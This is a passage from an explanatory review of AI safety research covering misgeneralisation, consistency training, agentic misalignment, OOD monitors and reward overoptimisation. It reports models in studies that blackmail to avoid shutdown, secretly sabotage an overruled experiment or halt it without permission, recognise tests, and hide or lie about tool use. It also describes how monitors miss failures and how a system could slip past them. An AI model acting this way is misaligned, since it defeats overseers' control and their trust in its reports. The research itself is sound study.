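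This is not the systematic study that Plaut had in mind. Mishra and colleagues varied only one feature, the position of the answer, in models far smaller than the ones companies now sell. Shah and colleagues had suggested estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when they change, and how that fraction depends on scale. Such an estimate for language models would be much more useful than another demonstration that the failure is possible.

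### When narrow training spreads too far

The arithmetic habit is a mild case of a problem that has alarmed many safety researchers. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on many others, which they called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists several kinds of training data that cause this, including harmful advice, examples of reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. It also cites a 2023 finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

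Emergent misalignment complicates the hope that better generalisation will make systems safer. Models that show it generalise far from a small amount of data, in a direction nobody wanted. A method that only made models generalise further would therefore strengthen bad lessons as well as good ones. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned too narrow a lesson about where rewards are, these models seem to learn too broad a lesson about how to behave. This breadth suggests that training changed something more general than a single habit, but behaviour alone does not establish whether that is a goal.

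### Training for consistent answers

Another robustness method starts from good behaviour that a model already has. A model may answer a question correctly when asked plainly but wrongly when the user mentions a different opinion. Or it may refuse a dangerous request but comply when the same request is part of a story. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures to ignore an irrelevant cue. The team at Google DeepMind trained the model to give its own response to the plain prompt even when the cue was present. This method doesn't need separate example answers, which can go out of date or come from a weaker model.

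They also tried training the model so that its internal activity, the numbers it computes while it reads, matched between the two prompts. An early experiment had suggested that this could work. They copied the activity from the plain prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the prompt with the cue. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

Both kinds of training made models less sycophantic, including the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on responses worked better against jailbreaks. It did not harm the models' general knowledge, and two of the larger models scored slightly higher afterwards. The sycophancy tests used different questions from the training data but the same cue, a user who favoured a wrong answer.

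Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether the benefit extends to new cues. They trained two models to ignore one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. The new cues swayed Llama 3.1 8B less often after this training. GPT OSS 20B did not improve on average, mainly because it became more susceptible to the only cue spread over several turns of conversation.

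Both models also became less likely to mention a cue when it had swayed them. This is a serious drawback because people who monitor a model's written reasoning rely on such mentions to notice that something has gone wrong. The training had rewarded the models for reproducing responses written without any cue, and those responses never mention one.

Imran and colleagues propose rewarding only the behaviour that matters. Let p be the share of a model's responses that give the suggested answer when the cue is present, and q the share that give it when the cue is absent. For a response to the prompt with the cue, let T be 1 if it gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. The response earns

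reward = −(p − q)(T − p)

If p is 40% and q is 5%, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that resists it gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as p approaches q. Mentioning the cue does not directly affect the reward.

With this reward, both models became less susceptible to the five new cues on average and mostly kept mentioning them, though GPT OSS 20B mentioned the training cue less often. The method needed only 64 questions, but it generated 128 responses to each of two versions of every question, or 16,384 in all.

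Consistency training can make good behaviour more robust, sometimes even in situations unlike the training data. As Irpan and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot supply good behaviour that the model lacks. If the model responds badly to the plain prompt, the training will teach it to respond the same way to altered versions of that prompt. Imran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani which found that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

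Developers could try to use the method against deception by training a model to act the same way whether or not it seems to be watched. But the model might still recognise that the unwatched situations are staged.

### From chats to agent tasks

Companies' own safety training provides the most practical test of whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. For years this training consisted mostly of conversations, but then companies began giving models tools and letting them act. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that safety training did not reliably prevent models from choosing harmful actions in invented scenarios that left them no other way to achieve their goals. In one scenario, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

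In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of the training meant to make the models harmless had been ordinary chat, without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar kind of task, the model fell back on what it had learned about how AI systems act from internet text, much of it science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

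The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios, so the team generated thousands in which an AI system could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the system didn't do so. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for this choice. Finally, they tried quite different training data, made up of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

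| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Resisting temptation, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios like those in the tests, even though the advice contained no agent tasks. The quality of the responses mattered a lot. Before training, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

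The difference was greater on other tests. Training on scenarios like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not on a separate set of automated checks, where the model trained on advice did best. The team calls training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

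Other kinds of training also generalised. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although none of the texts was about blackmail. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also made the model improve faster on the agent scenarios, even though it had no use for the tools in those chats.

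These results are nearly the reverse of emergent misalignment, because a small amount of good training in one setting improved behaviour in a very different one. They also suggest that the kind of variety in the training examples matters. Thousands of examples of the right action in the right sort of situation did little, while examples that explained the reasons did much more. This may be because the reasons rule out many of the wrong lessons that would fit the actions alone. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its methods work, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why the methods work. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encourages that.

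### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

A model could also score well by recognising tests. In a 2025 post, Greenblatt and Pan argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this enough to seriously undermine tests of its alignment, and that training on such tests seemed to be the cause. Anthropic had trained this model on scenarios resembling its own tests. If Greenblatt and Pan are right, a method meant to improve the model's behaviour partly taught it to behave well when it recognised a test.

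Anti-scheming training, which tries to stop models from covertly pursuing goals of their own, is hard to evaluate for the same reason. Test results would improve whether the model schemed less or just became better at recognising tests. New environments help rule out memorised answers, but they help less if the model can tell that they are artificial.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an AI agent working on a research project objects to an experiment that would change how another model describes its own internal states, and the team overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for instance by replacing a file so that the work appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*,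 never interfered secretly in 20 runs, but in 13 it stopped or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. So its honesty carried over to this scenario better than its respect for the team's decision.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures are not a fair ranking of models. Suspecting a test also did not reliably improve behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Models can also suspect a test without writing it down.

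Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model that shows how training could improve behaviour only where a model recognises the training. They first taught it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses the same questions labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. At first the model imitated each character about half the time and answered 40% of questions correctly under either label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy rose to 63% under that label and fell to zero under B. The model still had the knowledge to answer the questions labelled B, but refused them because the rewards had made it imitate Alice every time.

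In another version, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 improved the answers for that year, and further training on 2026 did the same for 2026, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. If a company kept retraining such a model on its latest failures, the model would improve each time but still fail on the next year's questions.

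Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these failures into their model, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces them. But the failures required only that the model could detect a difference between situations, not that it planned to deceive. They suggest that companies remove clues about the date from the tasks they give models and find ways to provide reliable feedback on any kind of task, so that fewer situations lie outside training.

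## Whether a system can notice unfamiliar situations and stop

Developers cannot train a system on every situation it will encounter, so some researchers want systems to notice unfamiliar situations and then stop or ask for help. A coffee robot that recognised a vase as something new could ask its owner about it instead of guessing. In principle this protects against wrong goals as well as poor skills, because even a robot without the right goal could detect that its training may not have settled what to do.

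### How detection works

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector first gives each input x a score S(x), which should be higher the less x resembles the training data. It then compares the score with a threshold t. If S(x) is above t, the system does something cautious, such as asking a person, refusing the task or switching to a safe routine. Developers can set t using familiar inputs alone, for instance so that only 1% of them trigger the alarm:

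P(S(x) > t) = 0.01, with x drawn from the training distribution

This fixes the rate of false alarms on familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches depends on how good the score is.

One simple score uses the system's own confidence. A neural network computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each option i, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all options j

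The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value suggests uncertainty. An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their outputs should match on familiar inputs but may differ on others, where training did not push them towards the same answer. *Support vector data description* (SVDD) fits a small sphere around the training data and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. Its modern form, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map the training inputs to points close to a centre, then scores each new input by its distance from that centre.

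Suppose a game agent can move left, move right or jump. The table gives invented results for two scenes.

| Detector | Familiar scene | Unfamiliar scene | Asks for help if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | logits 0, 3, 0, so 0.91 | logits 0, 0.3, 0, so 0.40 | below 0.6 |
| Ensemble: probability of moving right in three networks | 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, a spread of 0.05 | 0.40, 0.85, 0.10, a spread of 0.75 | spread above 0.3 |
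| Deep SVDD: distance from the centre (0, 0) | point (0.3, 0.4), so 0.5 | point (1.2, 1.6), so 2.0 | above 1 |

All three detectors work here, but each can fail. A network can give a confident answer on an unfamiliar input, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Deep SVDD can place an unfamiliar input near the centre if its network discards whatever makes the input unfamiliar.

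### Asking for help in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. It is a good test case because it stayed skilful while pursuing the wrong goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave such an agent an expert to consult. They trained the expert on levels with the coin in random places, then put the agent in 1,000 such levels. Whenever the agent's score crossed the threshold, the expert chose the agent's next action.

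With a low threshold for asking, the agent gets more coins but takes up more of the expert's time. Trinh and colleagues varied the threshold and compared methods that asked equally often. They did not assign a value to the expert's time because it would differ from one use to another.

Asking for help always beat not asking, but the agent asked at the wrong moments. With scores based on its action probabilities, it rarely asked when it reached the coin and usually asked after it had reached the wall and nothing had happened. Asking based on these scores did clearly worse than asking at random moments. Deep SVDD did about as well as asking at random when it used the agent's internal activity, and worse when it used the raw image.

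To see how much better a method could do, the team trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time on the test levels. Both did far better than any of the detectors. The one given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the agent's internal activity, and it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity probably did not represent the coin at all. In training the agent could earn every reward by heading for the wall, without tracking the coin. If so, no detector that relied on that activity could have registered that the coin had moved.

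Czempin, Trinh and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with a different rule, and Plaut reports the results. Once the agent asked for help, the expert took over for the rest of the level. The researchers compared each detector with a policy of handing over a random share p of levels from the start. If the agent averages a points alone and the expert averages b, this policy earns

(1 − p)a + pb

If, for example, the agent averaged 8 alone and its helper averaged 9.6, handing over a quarter of the levels at random would earn an average of 8.4. A useful detector should do better than random selection by picking out the levels where the agent needs help, but neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD did.

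Maximum softmax probability did beat random handovers, and so did a heuristic that ignores what is on the screen. At every time step, the agent asks for help with the same small probability q. The chance that it has asked by step n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.005, the chance that the agent has asked for help is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. An agent that collects the coin quickly will usually finish without asking, while one stuck at the wall will almost certainly ask eventually, so the heuristic concentrates help on levels that are going badly. Trinh and colleagues tested the same rule in 2024 under the name random asking, and it beat maximum softmax probability. The two studies got different results for that score, perhaps because help lasted for one action in the first and for the rest of the level in the second.

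Plaut's group suspects that the shift was too subtle for these detectors. The levels already vary in background, ground and monsters, all of which take up more of the picture than the coin. A detector has no basis for treating the coin as more important than the colour of the ground unless something in its training indicates this.

The heuristic's success depends on the fact that running to the wall in CoinRun does no harm. The agent can pursue the wrong goal, fail, wait and then ask for help. If touching the wall killed the agent, many of its requests would come too late. Plaut proposes this change, which would make the game a much better model of the failures that worry safety researchers.

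Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, found a similar pattern in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random did surprisingly well. Simple confidence scores beat Deep SVDD in ten of the 19 environments.

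They also had to choose thresholds without seeing the test conditions. To do this, they rehearsed with a poorly trained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. Choosing thresholds with the test conditions known improved results only slightly more in most environments. But in ten of the 19 environments, a more flexible policy trained on the test conditions did much better than the best method. The main limitation was therefore the simple rule of asking whenever one number crosses a threshold, rather than a poor choice of threshold.

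### Confidence in language models

Language models also compute a softmax probability for each possible next token, and researchers disagreed about whether these probabilities mean anything. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. A later version covers 15 models.

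The chat models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. Earlier work reported that base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, are well calibrated. This explains why researchers disagreed about whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model always gives 0.9 to its right answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones. Neither number matches how often the model is right, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Plaut and colleagues measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.5%, Llama 3 70B scored 81.7%, and Falcon 7B, which answered few questions correctly,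 scored 51.8%. Across the 14 models, the score was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.83).

A model can use these probabilities to decide when to decline a question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns nothing, a calibrated model with confidence p should answer when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c)

For c = 2, the threshold is two thirds. An overconfident model needs a different threshold, but Plaut and colleagues found a good one for each model using only 20 questions with known answers. Declining to answer when confidence was below that threshold substantially improved the scores.

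These models are now far behind the best, though the trend suggests that newer ones would do even better. A more serious limitation is that the experiment concerns whether a model has the right answer, not whether it has the right goal. An agent whose goal is to reach the wall may be very confident, with good reason, that moving right will get it there.

### Letting agents quit

Multiple-choice questions are also very different from the work that agents do. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents would abandon risky tasks when told they could. The researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but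 the note contains two addresses.

Each model did every task with each of three prompts. The first did not mention quitting. The second said the agent could quit at any time. The third said it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out bad consequences from any of its possible actions or needed more information to act safely. Another AI model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

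| Change from the ordinary prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Told when it must quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the detailed instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks. Its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 and its helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4o's safety rose from 0.89 to 1.87, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe.

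An agent can abandon most of its tasks without becoming less helpful only if it wasn't helping much before. With the ordinary prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.05 for helpfulness on tasks designed to go wrong. Quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work, where most tasks are safe to finish. Part of the safety gain also comes from the scoring, because an agent that quits before taking any risky action automatically gets the full 3 points.

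The experiment lacks an important comparison with a prompt that asks only for safety. The detailed prompt both allowed the agent to quit and urged it to be careful, so the careful wording alone might have improved safety. Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges this and plans to test the safety-only prompt. The result is still useful to someone running an agent today, since adding a paragraph to a prompt takes almost no effort. It is weaker evidence about whether agents can notice unfamiliar situations, because the prompt listed the warning signs and the agents only had to recognise them.

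### What theory can guarantee

A simple problem called "Heaven or Hell" shows why an agent facing permanent mistakes needs outside information. The agent begins with two possible actions. One leads to a place where it earns 1 point at every step forever, and the other to a place where it earns 0 forever. Nothing indicates which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, there is a version of the problem in which it chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2, and so loses at least T/2 points on average over T steps.

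Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake and can therefore safely try everything. That assumption is unsuitable for a robot surgeon. Plaut, Juan Liévano-Karim, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell replaced it with a mentor who can show the agent what to do. In Heaven or Hell, the agent asks once, copies the mentor and earns 1 point per step from then on.

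In larger problems the agent cannot ask about everything, so it has to carry over what it learns. The theorem assumes *local generalisation*, which means that lessons from one situation apply to similar ones, and apply less reliably as the similarity falls. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and asks for help when the current situation is too far from those it has experienced. Two quantities measure its performance over T steps. Its regret, Reg(T), is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own. The other, Q(T), is the number of times it asks for help. The theorem states that

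Reg(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0 as T grows

The agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's, while its requests become rarer. If Q(T) were √T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The theorem also limits permanent mistakes. In Heaven or Hell, an agent with a chance δ of choosing wrongly at the start has a regret of δT, so δ must shrink towards zero as T grows, although it can be above zero for any fixed T.

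The result holds in environments where the agent cannot start again after a mistake, and Plaut believes it is the first of its kind for unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environments. But it requires the agent to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which the CoinRun detectors could not do. It also requires a mentor who is always available and a limit on how complex the learned rules can be. The result compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers no protection from the mentor's errors.

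Sarah Liaw and Plaut studied what an agent can do without a mentor. At each step, their agent either acts on what it learned in training or abstains, which always earns 0. If it abstains, it does not find out what acting would have earned. Acting in a very unfamiliar situation could be disastrous, so they assume instead that rewards change gradually. If acting earns m in a fully familiar situation, then at a distance d from it, acting earns at least

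m − Ld

where L is the fastest rate at which rewards can change with distance. With m = 1 and L = 0.5, acting is safe up to a distance of 2, and at a distance of 3 it costs at most 0.5. The agent can afford to explore slightly beyond the safe region, because its mistakes there are small and it can learn from them. It always abstains in situations that are too far away, even though acting might be fine in some of them. The longer the agent will operate, the further it can explore.

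Liaw and Plaut prove that this agent's average regret, here measured against the best possible choices about when to act, also goes to zero. They have to assume that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which rarely holds in a changing world. Their agent also needs a safe way to do nothing, such as declining a question if it is a chatbot. This is harder for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, which cannot simply stop.

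The assumption of gradual change is least convincing for deception. A system that behaves well only while its developers are watching may become harmful after a tiny change in its surroundings. Plaut points out that the measure of distance can be chosen to suit the problem, so a good one would treat "watched" and "unwatched" as far apart. Building such a measure would require knowing in advance which small differences matter.

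### Systems that would not ask

An agent must also be willing to ask for help, and a misaligned one would probably hide its uncertainty. To address this, Plaut proposes making agents unsure of their objective during training, so that they have a reason to ask. The agent in the theorem works this way because it learns which actions are good from the mentor's demonstrations.

This is a fair reply for systems that are still forming their goals, but it offers little help with a finished system whose training went wrong. It also assumes the agent recognises the relevant uncertainty. The CoinRun agent had learned to head for the wall, apparently without representing the coin, so it had no uncertainty about the coin to report.

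A separate monitor does not need the agent's cooperation. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tests monitors that read a model's conversations and flag bad behaviour. The researchers tested a safety classifier on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of its training data. They also combined it with two OOD scores. One was perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the classifier's internal activity is:

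D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is a list of numbers describing the activity, μ is its average over safe training conversations, and Σ describes how much the numbers usually vary and how they vary together. The score is high when h is far from μ in a direction in which h normally varies little. The table shows the share of bad conversations that each monitor caught when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

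| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The average over these seven rows rises from 31% to 39%. The paper's averages are higher, rising from 39% to 46%, because they also include a familiar kind of failure that both monitors caught about 91% of the time. In another family of models, the best combination built on a small model matched or beat a classifier that was 20 times larger but didn't use OOD scores. An ensemble of five classifiers did slightly worse than one, because its members produced nearly the same outputs.

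OOD scores are therefore worth adding, but they barely improved detection of three of the seven failures. Perplexity has trouble detecting a lie about a failed tool for much the same reason that an image detector has trouble detecting a misplaced coin. Only a few words are unusual, and they have little effect on the average over the whole conversation. Training the classifier on more kinds of failure helped it recognise some new kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most of them.

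The OOD scores also flagged conversations that were unfamiliar but harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance made it flag 98.4%. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of bad conversations it caught. Developers can fix false alarms this way one kind at a time, as long as someone checks that each new kind of input is harmless.

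Checking a monitor's alarms takes a lot of work even when false alarms are rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million contain an unfamiliar failure. A monitor that catches 39% of them, with false alarms on 1% of the rest, would produce about 10,000 alarms, of which 39 would be real. Reviewers would have to read an average of more than 250 flagged conversations for each failure they found.

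### Alarms that come too late

One criticism of anomaly detection, another name for OOD detection, is that by the time a detector flags a rogue system, the system may be impossible to stop. A post that Hendrycks co-wrote in favour of anomaly detection lists this criticism, but argues that a good detector should give a warning well in advance and that any serious safety effort needs some way to catch the failures that prevention misses.

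Much depends on when the alarm is raised. A monitor that checks an action before the agent carries it out can block it, while one that reviews records overnight can only report the damage. People also respond slowly, so Plaut wants an agent to do nothing risky while it waits for an answer. In a small example of a late alarm, the CoinRun agent usually asked for help only after it had passed the coin.

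It also matters whether the system has to misbehave repeatedly. If a monitor has an independent 39% chance of catching each bad act, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of five. If the early misbehaviour is minor, developers would then probably have time to respond. But a system that waited for one decisive opportunity would have a 61% chance of getting past the monitor. The chances may not be independent, and even if they are, a monitor that catches 0.6% of insecure code has only a 3% chance of catching at least one of five examples.

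Anomalies are even harder to detect when someone is trying to hide them, and Hendrycks notes that researchers have paid little attention to this problem. A system that had information about what its monitor classifies as normal could try to make its harmful actions look ordinary, and a detector that flags only unusual inputs or outputs would then have little to flag.

### Looking for unusual reasons

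*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to address this weakness by examining why a system produced an output. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation founded by Christiano, set out the idea in 2022. One of its standard examples is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief took the diamond and fed the camera a fake picture, the system might make the same prediction, but the reason would now be the fake picture rather than the diamond.

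The method starts with a set of cases that developers trust, such as days when the diamond was certainly safe. They look for an explanation of how the network's internal workings produce its predictions in those cases. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction in a new case. If it doesn't, they treat the case as an anomaly, even if the input and output both look ordinary. A harmless novelty should not count as an anomaly as long as the explanation still holds.

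Finding the explanation is the difficult step, and the Center proposed the approach without a practical way to do this for large networks. The Mahalanobis distance is a related but much cruder method, because it measures whether internal activity is unusual without explaining how that activity leads to the output. Nearly all of the Swahili conversations looked abnormal by this measure, for example, even though their content was as safe as before. Internal activity can also look normal when something important has changed, because networks tend to discard distinctions that did not matter in training, as the CoinRun agent apparently did with the coin.

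A full explanation of the network's reasons might avoid both mistakes, but it would still depend on the trusted cases. If a system had behaved well in training only to avoid correction, that motive would be part of what developers recorded as normal. The detector would have to catch the first time that motive led the system to behave differently, before the system had finished acting.

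## Whether learned reward models must withstand optimisation

A reward model has a harder task than a monitor that checks whatever a system happens to do, because training steers the system towards the outputs that the reward model scores highest, including those it scores too highly. Some researchers conclude that many alignment methods will fail unless reward models become much more robust. Others expect regular human feedback to correct these errors before they matter.

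### How the learned score and true quality separate

Training a chatbot against a reward model moves its responses away from the ones people compared. Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, whereas nobody chose Indiana's patients because their X-rays would mislead a pneumonia detector brought from another hospital. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model therefore has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation will lead to, as well as on those that people have already judged.

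Suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x². People compare only answers of up to 100 words, and the reward model learns to score them as 3x. Within that range, its score is off by at most 0.25.

| Length of answer | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 6 | 4 |
| 300 words | 9 | 3 |
| 400 words | 12 | 0 |

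A chatbot trained to raise the learned score will keep writing longer answers. Their quality peaks at 200 words, and at 400 words they are no better than an empty answer. Developers who watched only the learned score would not know when to stop training.

Real reward models make similar mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions optimised models that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

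### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues also measured how quality changes during optimisation. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised chatbots against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

They measured the chatbot's drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the original model π₀:

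KL = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))], with the response y drawn from π

This is zero if the model has not changed. A simple way to optimise is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest learned score, which gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, the true score closely followed

d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n responses

d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning

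Here α represents the early gain, and β represents the damage that builds up with drift. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using values of n up to 1,000, then checked it at values up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution.

The same pattern appears in newer kinds of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap AI judge to check each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both the cheap judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In the largest model's medical training, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. In the same model's scientific training,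 the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the cheap judge's rose.

### Plans that rely on learned overseers

Gleave, of the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, and colleagues argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this weakness threatens most plans for aligning advanced AI. Most of these plans use "helper" systems, such as reward models, to train or check the main system that will act in the world. If the main system can exploit its helpers' mistakes, it may end up misaligned even though the helpers were not. Gleave and colleagues rated the danger for five approaches, though they called their ratings subjective.

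| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that they can't check alone. A system trained by imitation learning only copies demonstrations, so it gains little from exploiting an AI helper, but its performance levels off near that of people. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a model trained by imitation and improves it by letting it ask copies of itself questions. Auditing tools inspect a system without supplying its training signal, but they still come under some optimisation pressure if developers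 keep adjusting the training until the system passes the audit.

The main system does not need to be clever or hostile to exploit a helper, because quite simple search procedures find inputs that fool neural networks. Gleave and colleagues estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would do so only afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Their bar for a solution was low, requiring only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

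### Attempts to defend Go programs

Gleave and colleagues' main evidence that even a very capable helper could still have such weaknesses comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a program can be far better than any human and still lose to a bad player. The researchers trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent won 97% of games after training with less than 14% as much computation as KataGo had used. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo misjudged. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other programs with the same weakness.

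Go should be an easy place to fix such a problem, since players have few legal moves and the programs train by playing to win. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original opponent, but further training raised that opponent's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.
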